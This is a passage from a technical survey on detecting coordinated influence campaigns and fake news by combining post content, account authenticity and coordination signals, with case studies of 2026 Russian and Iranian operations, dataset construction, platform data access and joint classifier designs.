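A score of 1 means "possibly", 2 or 3 means "likely", and 4 means "definitely". Coordination counts double, on the reasoning that one deceiver can cause confusion, but it takes many accounts to distort what a whole network appears to believe.

The table also shows why no single dimension is enough. The conspiracy theorist's content is distorted, but the activity is probably not strategic, while the botnet's activity probably is strategic even if its content is sound. Parody accounts misstate who runs them, whereas the people manipulating the poll may use their own accounts. Crowds reacting to the news can look coordinated, and a deepfake needs no coordination. Covertness comes closest to being enough, since every rating above "unlikely" requires it, but keeping a secret is not in itself a distortion. The bots sharing health information differ from the botnet only in disclosure,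 so a system that measured only content, accounts and coordination would give both the same score, even if its measurements were perfect.

### Intent, diligence and legitimate secrecy

"Strategic" implies intent, and Malkamäki and colleagues accept that intent is usually impossible to verify directly. They propose accumulating evidence instead, which is reasonable for an investigator who can keep looking. But a classifier trained on the final rating would learn to reproduce annotators' guesses about motives.

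Epistemic diligence is also difficult to label. Fact-checkers can establish whether a child cut off a woman's hair last week, but it is much harder to judge whether a post about immigration engages fairly with competing claims, and annotators' politics will affect their answers. Under the framework, analysts must also examine official claims as critically as any others, and its developers concede that a lack of diligence is common in mainstream debate. If annotators applied the standard strictly, they would label much of an ordinary news feed as distorted. The paper is a conceptual survey with no labelled dataset, so it does not measure how often two annotators would agree.

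Coordination has a similar problem. The definition requires deliberate organisation, yet the table lists people reacting to a news event as process distortion. Malkamäki and colleagues also discuss an interest group that tries out several messages through different people and then promotes the one that spreads furthest. The group coordinates, and not necessarily openly, so it should be "likely" to be strategic. The researchers consider this unlikely if the content is careful, because they don't regard this kind of coordination as distortion, but they admit that an opponent of the group might disagree. Two annotators following the same instructions could therefore give opposite labels.

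Legitimate anonymous speech can also look suspicious. The framework allows people to hide their names and counts only pretending to be someone else as covert misrepresentation. This protects an anonymous critic of a government but not a dissident who poses as a foreign student. The dissident gets the same profile as the user with sockpuppets, and only a person who knows the context can tell them apart.

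These objections apply most strongly to the overall rating. The separate answers are still useful to an investigator, especially if the system reports amounts instead of yes or no. Malkamäki and colleagues suggest using the share of a campaign's content or accounts that is distorted, and they want a human to approve any action.

### Invented journalists and a false think tank

Two operations exposed in October 2026 show how much a joint system's performance depends on what it predicts. Nobody has published a test of classifiers on either operation, so we can only infer how well they would perform from descriptions of the operations.

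OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. The Russian operators appear to have controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for, and that much of what it published was their original research. The operators also produced forgeries, including two fake recordings described in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In the other, an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government issued a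 denial.

A content classifier might have caught the recordings, especially after the denial, but it would probably have passed the centre's research. It could even have been right to pass one of the operation's most successful stories. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and coverage in Poland then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. An article reporting the event could be entirely accurate, because the deception was in the email to the schools.

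An account classifier would also have had little evidence to use, because the researchers were real people and the email didn't have to go through a social network. A joint system could have connected the forged recordings to the centre if the same accounts had promoted both. But OpenAI inferred who controlled the centre from conversations about wages, hiring and firing in the operators' ChatGPT accounts, and a social media platform wouldn't have access to those conversations.

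The case also shows that a campaign's profile depends on which activities are counted as part of it. The centre's research alone involves covert actors and perhaps sound content, so it rates "possibly", or "likely" if directing unwitting employees counts as coordination. Including the forged recordings could raise the rating to "definitely".

A related Russian operation relied even more on genuine content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an address in Israel. Of the 36 institute articles OpenAI examined, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A content classifier would presumably have labelled many of them as genuine. The accounts promoting the institute were more suspicious, because some looked like ordinary users but did little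 except post its articles.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly about the US-Iran conflict. At least 21 of the articles, under four of the names, appeared in the Middle East Monitor, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. A content classifier might have missed these articles, even if it considered the publisher, because the outlets were real and an article can be slanted without making a claim that a fact-checker would rate false. An account classifier limited to social media might have caught the operation's mass-produced comments, but these attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the articles a 4 and the comments a 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

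A joint system could have done better by treating bylines as actors. Seven writers with no verifiable past, publishing on the same subject in overlapping outlets, would give an editor reason to phone them and check that they exist. Real freelancers can have similar records, so the pattern alone would not justify a ban.

### The Doppelgänger wave of October 2026

Doppelgänger is a Russian influence operation known for cloning the websites of real newspapers. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, describes a new wave aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 50 accounts posing as Israelis and French voters each posted once on X between 7 and 9 October, in bursts timed to the second. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts in replies to unrelated popular posts, at least 150,000 times by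 Alethea's estimate. They added no text, so that keyword searches would miss the replies. Many of the original posts linked to fake articles on copies of Walla!, Le Parisien and Le Point.

| Part of the operation | Evidence for a content classifier | Evidence for an account classifier | What a joint system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Fears and opinions, with few claims to check | One post from a month-old account | Many posts within seconds of each other, linking to the same few sites |
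| Amplifiers | No text | Bare profiles, similar usernames and nearly simultaneous creation dates | A trail from each account to the personas' posts |
| Cloned sites | Specific false claims, if the classifier can get through the redirects | None | Images that also appear in the personas' posts |

One persona wrote, "I keep a go-bag by the door, ready to flee to the airport." No fact-checker could rate that sentence, and MisBot's labelled sample would have excluded the persona's account because it posted too little. A system whose target is "false post spread by fake accounts" would miss this post, even though over a thousand fake accounts existed to spread such posts.

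The amplifiers were much easier to catch without a joint system. All those Alethea sampled were created in the same 8.5-hour period on 5 October. By 10 October only about 38,000 of their quote-posts were still visible, which Alethea attributes to suspensions by X. These accounts could be removed without deciding whether the articles were true. But the operators can quickly replace the accounts and send readers to the same sites. They created most of the amplifiers two days before using them, whereas they had registered the cloned sites in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months. A system that predicts campaigns would continue to track the sites after the accounts have gone, although better-disguised personas would make the links harder to find.

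Other evidence only partly supports Alethea's account. InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article, reports that US officials familiar with intelligence didn't know of this campaign. But intelligence agencies had noticed that Doppelgänger and the Russian firm behind it were becoming more active. X announced that it had blocked 13,000 accounts tied to Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations, but this doesn't show that Alethea's accounts were among them. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes Kremlin-linked fake media and invented experts in Israel, which makes the campaign more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

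Alethea attributes the wave to Doppelgänger because the methods and cloned newspapers match earlier waves, but acknowledges that commercial vendors sell parts of the same toolkit. The attribution is so far less certain than the coordination, which a joint system could detect without knowing who was responsible.

### Matching the target to the action

A good rule is to predict the fact that would justify the action the platform plans to take. To put a warning label on a post, for example, a platform needs to know whether the post's content is false, so the system should predict the verdict a fact-checker would give. The platform should use evidence about the account only to decide which posts to check first.

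To remove an account, the platform needs to know whether the account breaks its account rules. Under rules like Meta's, that means knowing whether the account is inauthentic, which neither automation nor a false post proves. Evidence from the wider network can help identify a fake account, but the prediction should still be about that account. Otherwise the local researchers at the Social Research Center could lose their accounts because of an employer they unknowingly worked for.

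A joint system used for investigations should predict which groups of accounts, posts and sites may belong to one campaign. It can rank these groups and show the evidence on content, actors and coordination separately. Investigators can then look for disclosure, legitimate reasons for secrecy and signs of intent, which are hard for the system to judge.

The actions also call for different levels of certainty. If a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a missed case costs $c_m$, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

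$$\frac{c_w}{c_w+c_m}$$

If removing a real user is nine times as bad as missing a fake one, the threshold for removing an account is a 90% probability that it is fake. If a wasted investigation is a quarter as bad as a missed campaign, the threshold for investigating is a 20% probability that there is a campaign. One combined score can't guide both decisions, even with two thresholds, because a high score may reflect strong evidence about the post and hardly any about the account.

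The label "false post spread by fake accounts" suits only a measure that requires both conditions, such as a rule that reduces a false post's reach when fake accounts have inflated it. None of the actions above requires both. A warning on a false post is justified regardless of who spread it, as is removing a fake account that posted nothing false. An investigation limited to false posts would have missed much of both October operations.

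## Assembling posts, accounts and spread in one dataset

A joint system needs training records of who posted what, who shared it and when, whichever target the builder chooses. Most public datasets contain only part of this information, so the builder usually has to gather the rest.

### Nodes, edges and times

A heterogeneous graph suits this data well. Nodes for accounts, posts, articles and publishers cover most needs. Malkamäki and colleagues use a simpler version with two kinds of node, content and actors, and note that such a graph can extend across several platforms.

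If 500 posts link to one article, giving the article its own node lets the dataset builder store the fact-checker's verdict once and see that the posts are 500 copies of one case. Publisher nodes help the builder check whether a classifier has learned anything beyond which websites to distrust.

| Edge | Connects | Time to record |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Account to account | When it began or, if the platform doesn't reveal this, when the collector first saw it |
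| Post | Account to a post it wrote | When the post appeared |
| Repost | Account to someone else's post | When the account reposted it |
| Reply | Post to the post it answers | When the reply appeared |
| Link | Post to article | When the post appeared |
| Publication | Publisher to article | When the article appeared, and any later edits |

Some people link to a hoax to debunk it, so whoever builds the dataset can't copy the label "false" from an article to every post that mentions it.

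The builder should store the time of collection as well as the time of each event. A classifier trained on October posts with follower counts downloaded in December would be using information that the platform couldn't have had in October. Profiles and articles also change, so dated copies are worth keeping.

Even a complete graph of this kind leaves out most of the audience, because someone who reads a hoax without interacting with it creates no edge. Malkamäki and colleagues point out that the vast majority of users are spectators.

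### Measuring how a story spread

The reposts of a story form a propagation tree, from which a builder can calculate four common features:

- **Depth** is the number of steps from the source to the most distant account.
- **Breadth** is the largest number of accounts at any one depth.
- **Speed** is how long the story takes to reach a given number of accounts.
- **Structural virality** is the average number of steps between two accounts in the tree, taken over all pairs.

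For a tree of $n$ accounts in which $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between accounts $i$ and $j$, structural virality is

$$\nu=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}$$

If a celebrity posts a story and 10,000 fans repost it directly, the value is just under 2, because nearly every pair of accounts connects through the celebrity. If the story passes along chains of friends instead, the value is higher for the same number of reposts.

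Platforms tend to credit every repost to the original author. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) describes the result on Twitter as a star, with the author in the middle and everyone else one step away. In a star, depth is always 1, breadth is the number of reposters, and structural virality is $2-2/n$, so three of the four features add no information beyond the tree's size. Replies are easier because each one identifies the post it answers.

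The usual remedy is to guess the path from who follows whom and who posted first, which is called time-inferred diffusion. If an account follows several earlier sharers, the builder has to pick one of these candidates. Suppose Ana posts a story at 10:00, Bo reposts it at 10:02, Cy at 10:05 and Dee at 10:09. Cy follows Ana and Bo, while Dee follows only Cy. The same four events can produce three different trees:

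| Rule | Inferred path | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality | Accounts reached through Bo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the original author | Ana to each of the others | 1 | 3 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Credit the earliest candidate | Ana to Bo and Cy, Cy to Dee | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Credit the latest candidate | Ana to Bo to Cy to Dee | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |

If Bo is a bot, the second tree implies that it had no influence, while the third implies that everyone after it got the story through it. A joint system that uses such trees could learn a pattern about bots that comes only from the rule used to build the trees.

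*How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) argues that all earlier methods rest on simplifying assumptions about what users saw, when they saw it and how they behave. It offers a probabilistic reconstruction instead. The 2020 study of trolls took a different approach and also built a "flow graph", which keeps every possible path of influence between the reposters. A cautious dataset builder can generate several plausible trees and drop any feature that varies greatly between them. Size and speed are safe to keep because neither depends on who got the story from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues relied on inferred trees to compare how deep true and false stories travelled, but not to compare cascade sizes.

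### Building a coordination network

A coordination network connects accounts that behave alike, for example by sharing the same links. This can reveal fake accounts in one campaign, which may not follow each other or appear in the same tree. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) set out a method that many later studies adopted with small changes. An example with four accounts and five links is small enough to work through by hand.

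The first step is to make a two-mode table in which the rows are accounts, the columns are items, and each cell counts how often the account shared the item. The items can also be hashtags, images or reposted messages.

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Account D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

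**2. Reduce the weight of common items.** Link 1 might be a national newspaper's front page, and sharing it says little about anyone. The standard correction is called TF-IDF. In the notation of *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), it multiplies each count $c_{aj}$ by an "inverse document frequency":

$$x_{aj}=c_{aj}\,\mathrm{idf}_j,\qquad \text{here with}\quad \mathrm{idf}_j=\log_2\frac{N}{n_j}$$

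$N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that shared item $j$. All four accounts shared link 1, so its weight is $\log_2(4/4)=0$. Two accounts shared each of the other links, so each of those links has a weight of $\log_2(4/2)=1$.

**3. Compare the accounts.** Each account is now a list of five numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no weighted item in common:

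$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j x_{aj}x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

A and B have links 2 and 3 in common, which gives $2/(\sqrt2\times\sqrt3)=0.82$. C and D get 0.71, B and C get 0.41, and the other three pairs get 0. Without the second step, A and D would have scored 0.41 because both shared the newspaper's front page.

**4. Apply a time window.** Two people who share an article in the same second are more suspicious than two who share it in the same week. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes how a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, linked accounts only if they retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance. One way to add a window is to treat the same link in different periods as different items. If C and D shared link 5 three days apart, it becomes two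 items with a weight of 2 each. The similarity of C and D falls to 0, and the similarity of B and C falls to 0.26 because C now has an unusual item that B lacks.

**5. Set a threshold.** The builder removes every connection below some minimum similarity. Without the time window, the example gives:

| Minimum similarity | Connections left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A–B, B–C, C–D | One chain of four accounts |
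| 0.5 | A–B, C–D | Two pairs |
| 0.75 | A–B | One pair |
| 0.9 | None | No coordination |

**6. Finding communities.** The simplest method treats every connected set of accounts as a group. Larger networks usually need an algorithm such as Louvain, which appears repeatedly among the methods in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024). Louvain looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. At a threshold of 0.3, it would split the chain at its weakest connection, between B and C.

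A threshold can thus reduce the number of coordinated accounts found from four to zero. C and D also show a weakness of the method, because their high score comes from a single shared link, and D shared nothing else of any weight. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* deals with this by excluding accounts with fewer than ten retweets. That makes sense statistically, but a similar rule would have excluded the Doppelgänger personas, which posted once each.

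The 2020 method then keeps only the most similar 0.5% of connections. A percentage is easy to set on any platform, but there is always a top 0.5%, even among people who have never coordinated. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), on the 2024 US election, tried many combinations of two thresholds, one for the similarity of a pair and one for how central an account is in the network, and used the density of the remaining groups as the sign of coordination. The researchers also checked their method against accounts from 26 known influence campaigns and a control group of ordinary users, which is stronger evidence than a dense cluster alone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applies much the same procedure to video and shows one cluster whose accounts used identical sequences of hashtags.

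A null model addresses the problem more directly by estimating how similar accounts would look without coordination, so that the builder can keep only the similarities that exceed that estimate. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* presents one that combines evidence from several indicators, which should help detect campaigns that vary their links but reuse their hashtags.

You can't tell from coordination alone whether accounts are fake or their posts are false, whatever threshold you use to detect it. The White Helmets search found two groups of coordinated accounts, one attacking the organisation and the other supporting it. A joint dataset should store membership of such a group as a feature of the account and take the labels for fake accounts and false posts from other sources.

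### What TwiBot-22 and MGTAB contain

Researchers who want to avoid this work can start with existing datasets. Two of the richest for accounts are *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues) and the smaller *MGTAB* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023).

| | TwiBot-22 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled accounts | 1,000,000 | 10,199 |
| Share of bots | 14.0% | 26.9% |
| Source of labels | Models guided by 1,000 expert judgements | Nine experts per account, by majority |
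| Label accuracy in the teams' own checks | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| Kinds of node | Accounts, posts, lists, hashtags | Accounts |
| Kinds of relation | 14 | 7 |
| Other labels | None | Stance on one issue |
| Labels for whether posts are true | None | None |

TwiBot-22 comes closer to the schema above. Feng and colleagues started from the account of NeurIPS, an AI conference, and followed connections outward, choosing neighbours with very different profiles. The dataset has 88 million posts and 170 million edges. It has no nodes for articles or publishers, but researchers could in principle extract links from the posts and match them to fact-checks.

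MGTAB has better account labels but a less detailed graph. Its team began with 100 accounts that were active in the debate over Japan's release of nuclear wastewater into the ocean. They collected 135 million posts and discarded accounts with little connection to the debate, which left just over 40 million posts. They then converted the posts into lists of numbers and averaged these into one list per account. The averages suit an account classifier but rule out a joint one, because fact-checks can't be matched to individual posts. The stance labels can't replace fact-checks, because they record whether an account was for, against or neutral, and people on either side can post true or false claims. Two of the dataset's seven relations connect accounts that used the same links or hashtags, which is a simple form of coordination network.

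The team also removed accounts without followers or friends. That tidies the graph, but newly created fake accounts often have neither.

### Putting both labels on the same records

A dataset builder can start from posts or from accounts. Accounts removed in a platform takedown come with unusually good labels, because the platform may have seen sign-up details and IP addresses that outsiders can't. But they cover only the campaigns the platform caught, and most of their posts will have no fact-check. Starting from fact-checked posts usually works better. The builder collects posts that make a claim a fact-checker has rated, adds true posts of similar topic and reach, and then labels the accounts that spread them.

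Labelling accounts quickly becomes the main expense. If 2,000 posts have 20 sharers each and three people judge every account, up to 120,000 judgements are needed. Labelling five randomly chosen sharers per post reduces this to at most 30,000 and still allows researchers to compare the proportion of sharers that are bots. Crowd workers are cheaper than experts but less reliable. Feng and colleagues put the accuracy standard of TwiBot-20, their earlier crowd-labelled dataset, at 80%.

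Weak supervision can extend a small set of careful labels to many more accounts by combining sources that are cheap and often wrong. For TwiBot-22, it worked like this:

1. Five experts judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts. The team used 800 of these for training and kept 200 for testing.
2. Eight hand-written rules, covering such things as spam keywords and verified status, and seven trained models gave provisional labels. The team discarded the 40% of each model's predictions that were least certain.
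3. A program called Snorkel weighed the sources against each other and produced a probability for each account.
4. The team trained a final model on these probabilities and used it to label the million accounts.

The final labels matched the experts on 90.5% of the 200 test accounts, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is not much better than the 86% or so that a rule calling every account human would have scored if bots were as common in the test set as in the whole dataset. If 9.5% of all the labels are wrong, the dataset contains 95,000 mistakes, compared with 140,000 labelled bots. Weak supervision is a sensible way to label accounts that nobody has time to judge, but the accounts used to test a joint system need human labels.

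The final dataset should record each label's source, date and certainty. It should leave the label blank where it is unknown, because an account that no platform has removed may still be fake, and a claim that no fact-checker has examined may still be false.

### How label errors hide a real difference

Suppose bots make up 20% of the accounts around false posts and 10% of those around true posts. The labels are 85% accurate, about as good as MisBot's, and for simplicity they are equally accurate for bots and humans. If the real share of bots is $p$, the labels will show

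$$0.85\,p+0.15\,(1-p)=0.15+0.7\,p$$

The first term is the bots that the labels catch, and the second is the humans they mistake for bots.

| | Real share of bots | Share according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Around false posts | 20% | 29% |
| Around true posts | 10% | 22% |
| Difference | 10 points | 7 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Finding a real bot among the sharers would raise the probability that a post is false from 50% to 67%, but finding an account labelled as a bot would raise it only to 57%. A study would also need about three times as many accounts to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence. A builder who knows the error rates can recover the real shares of 20% and 10% by reversing the formula, subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.7. However, this corrects only the totals, not the individual labels that the classifier learns from.

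Errors can also create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose bots make up 10% of the accounts around both true and false posts, but annotators treat dubious claims as a sign of automation. They mistake 15% of the humans around true posts for bots, and 25% of those around false posts. The share of accounts labelled as bots is then 22% for true posts and 31% for false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4 when the real one is 1. This is worse than the first problem because a larger sample only makes the mistaken result look more certain. To reduce the risk, the builder can hide the post and its fact-check from annotators when they judge the account.

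### Access to data in late 2026

The platforms control most of the data. X charges $0.005 for each post and $0.010 for each user profile that a program downloads through its interface. Ordinary customers can download at most 3 million posts a month, and X offers more only through individually negotiated contracts. Collecting the posts and profiles of TwiBot-22 again would cost about $451,000 at these prices and take two and a half years under the monthly cap.

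Checking whether posts still exist is expensive too. X normally charges only once for the same post within a day, but it charges again the next day. Checking 100,000 posts every day for a month would use up the entire cap and cost up to $15,000.

In the European Union, researchers can also use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to give them access to data. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these are services that reach 10% of the EU's population each month, and they risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission added Reddit to its list of these platforms in August 2026.

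Article 40(12) covers public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures under this provision. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would give eligible researchers free access, speed up applications and stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping (collecting data directly from web pages). X has six months to make these changes, so they may not arrive until January 2027. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the effort to overturn the fine.

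Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that researchers need more than permission to access platform data. They compared what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections with what the companies' research interfaces returned. On Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts that users saw. This minimum is especially harmful to a joint dataset because new fake accounts tend to have few followers. The interfaces also take up to four days to add content, so they never include stories that vanish after 24 hours. Meta limits a researcher to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts can use them all.

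Many details about each post are also missing. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the fields one by one and found that Instagram sends a browser 236 fields about a single post, while Meta's research interface returns 100. The missing fields include signs that a platform had detected AI-generated content or made a post harder to share, which could have served as labels.

Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, which might include platforms' internal flags for suspicious accounts. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act* (2025) set out the procedure in July 2025, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any applications. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a systemic risk to the EU and meet strict security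 standards. They don't have to be based in Europe, but they need a separate application for each platform, which makes it harder to follow a campaign across platforms.

Open networks are far easier to study. On Bluesky, one free request returns an account's entire public record. *xbill*, a hobby website, downloads any Bluesky account and shows what the same data would have cost on X. Mastodon is also open, although its accounts are spread over many independently run servers. However, findings from open networks may not apply to other platforms. A campaign aimed at X users may leave no trace on Bluesky, and fact-checkers who look for popular claims have less reason to look there.

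### Deleted posts and suspended accounts

A platform that works well removes fake accounts and sometimes false posts, so researchers who collect data later find fewer of the cases a joint system needs. Bekavac and Palmieri found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some of the posts that became inaccessible had reached millions of views. Most of the Doppelgänger quote-posts disappeared within days.

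The reason a post disappeared would be a useful label, but researchers often can't find it out. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the interface's error codes didn't distinguish posts TikTok had removed from posts by accounts that had become private. Anyone building a dataset who treats every missing post as a violation will therefore mislabel people who only made their accounts private.

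Missing accounts can distort the comparison between true and false posts, but they don't always. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 accounts around false posts are bots, compared with 100 of the 1,000 around true posts. If the platform removes 60% of the bots in each group before anyone collects the data, bots make up 80 of the remaining 880 accounts (9.1%) around false posts and 40 of the remaining 940 (4.3%) around true posts. The dataset is missing 180 bots, but the likelihood ratio is 2.1, close to the original 2.0.

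Now suppose the platform removes 60% of the bots around false posts but only 20% of those around true ones, perhaps because users report hoaxes more often. The shares become 9.1% and 8.2%, and the ratio falls to 1.1. A researcher would conclude that bots are useless as evidence, even though they were originally twice as common around false posts. The higher losses among political posts on TikTok suggest that uneven removal is a realistic concern.

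The best protection is to collect posts and profiles as they appear and check later which have disappeared. When one disappears, the builder keeps the record, adds the date and leaves the reason blank unless the platform gives one. Collection has to start before anyone knows which stories are false, so the builder will store a great deal of ordinary speech. Some people will delete posts because they regret what they wrote. For those posts, the builder can delete the text and keep only the time and the connections, which is enough for most propagation and coordination features but not for the content classifier.

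## Feeding account signals into a fake news classifier

The simplest joint design passes information one way, from accounts to posts. One component describes the accounts that published or shared a story, and a content classifier uses this description and the text to predict whether the story is fake. The system does not use the result to improve its assessment of the accounts.

Feeding account signals into a fake news classifier avoids the need for records that label both the story and the account, which are scarce. A builder can train the account component on labelled bots and the content classifier on fact-checked stories, even if no account appears in both datasets. Several well-known systems use no account labels.

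### From suspicion scores to social networks

Ruchansky, Seo and Liu (2017), in *CSI*, presented a system that learns a suspicion score for each user from the stories that user engages with. It has three parts, called Capture, Score and Integrate:

- **Capture** processes the posts about an article hour by hour. Its inputs are the number of posts, the time since the last active hour, the text, and a summary of who was posting. A recurrent neural network, which handles a sequence one step at a time, condenses all this into a list of numbers.
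- **Score** starts from a network in which the link between two users counts the articles that both engaged with. It compresses user $i$'s links into a list of 50 numbers, $y_i$, and turns the list into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1.
- **Integrate** averages the scores of everyone who engaged with the article, adds this average to the output of Capture, and classifies the article.

The scoring step is

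$$\tilde y_i=\tanh(W_u y_i+b_u),\qquad s_i=\sigma(w_s\cdot\tilde y_i+b_s)$$

where training adjusts $W_u$, $w_s$, $b_u$ and $b_s$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the article labels guide the training. A high score therefore means roughly that a user behaves like people who share false stories, which many sincere people do. Ferrara describes CSI as detecting the bots that spread fake news, but Ruchansky and colleagues had no account labels with which to test that. They did find that the scores correlated with the share of fake stories among those a user engaged with (0.53 on Twitter and 0.49 on Weibo). That is unsurprising, since they trained the system to tell fake stories from true ones. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) adds the objection that a single score treats a user as equally suspicious at all times.

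Four years later, *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (Dou, Shu and colleagues, 2021) used sharers' other tweets. Its system, UPFD, assumes that people share stories that fit their existing beliefs. The team downloaded the latest 200 tweets of each account that had retweeted a story, almost 20 million in total. BERT, an early language model, converted each tweet into a list of numbers, and the team averaged these lists to describe each account. They then inferred a repost tree by assuming that each account had got the story from the most recent sharer it followed. A graph neural network updated each account's description using those of its neighbours in the tree, then averaged the descriptions. A classifier combined this average with the text of the story.

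UPFD builds a separate tree for each story, so an account that shares two stories appears as two unrelated nodes. In *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023) distinguish this design from one that places many stories and users in a single graph. A single graph lets the system connect a new story to earlier ones through the users who shared them.

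*Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (Chandra, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) presents one example, SAFER, which links users to the articles they shared and to the users they follow. Each user's description starts as a list of the words in the articles they shared. SAFER updates these descriptions twice, averages those of the users who shared a given article, and combines the average with a description of the article's text.

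Su, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mining User-aware Multi-relations for Fake News Detection*, put more weight on relations between users. Their system, Us-DeFake, has one layer for stories, tweets and retweets and another for users, with links between users who follow each other. It learns a list of numbers $z_j$ for each user such that comparing two users' lists predicts whether they are linked. It then adds the user's list to the list $h_i$ that describes a tweet by that user:

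$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+z_j$$

The tweet's description now reflects its author's position in the social network, and further updates carry this information to the story. The user layer needs no labels. Su and colleagues assume that credible users tend to follow each other, so a person's connections indicate how far to trust their posts.

### What these systems gained over text

| System | Test data | Measure | Best text-only version or rival | Full system |
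|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Twitter | Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| CSI | Weibo | Accuracy | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| UPFD | PolitiFact | Accuracy | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| UPFD | GossipCop | Accuracy | 85.8% | 97.2% |
| SAFER | GossipCop | F1, fake class | 68.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFER | HealthStory | F1, fake class | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Us-DeFake | PolitiFact | Accuracy | 77.2% | 97.9% |
| Us-DeFake | GossipCop | Accuracy | 76.8% | 97.4% |

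For SAFER, the text-only figures come from the stronger of the two text models that Chandra and colleagues ran themselves.

The full systems also use information that has little to do with who shares the news. In CSI, adding only the timing of posts to the text raised accuracy to 85.4% on Twitter and 93.9% on Weibo, and user information then added 3.8 and 1.4 points. In the Us-DeFake experiments, a graph neural network that included tweets and retweets but no users already reached 91.4% and 94.1%.

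Some of the text models were also weak baselines. Two of the four that Su and colleagues tested were right less than half the time on GossipCop, where labeling every story real would have been right 60% of the time. Dou and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their data, or about 63 PolitiFact stories, which is very little for learning how false stories read.

The posting histories in UPFD seem to carry useful information. When the team replaced them with profile details such as follower counts, accuracy fell to 77.4% on PolitiFact and 92.2% on GossipCop. But an existing model that used readers' comments came within about 1.5 points of UPFD on both datasets. The team also used the latest tweets available at collection, so some probably postdate the stories being classified.

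Later improvements to UPFD can be hard to interpret. Xu (2025), in *Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features*, added two numbers to each node: how many links it has and how densely its neighbours are linked. Macro-F1 on PolitiFact rose from 0.775 to 0.834, but Dou and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.847 for the original system, so much of the gain may come from a weaker rerun of the baseline.

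SAFER provides the best evidence of what such systems learn about users. Chandra and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that labels an article fake if its sharers have mostly shared fake articles before. The rule scored an F1 of 77.2% on GossipCop, better than the text models they ran, but only 8.2% on the health news in HealthStory. On GossipCop, 38% of users had shared only fake articles, compared with about 10% on HealthStory, where most shared both real and fake ones.

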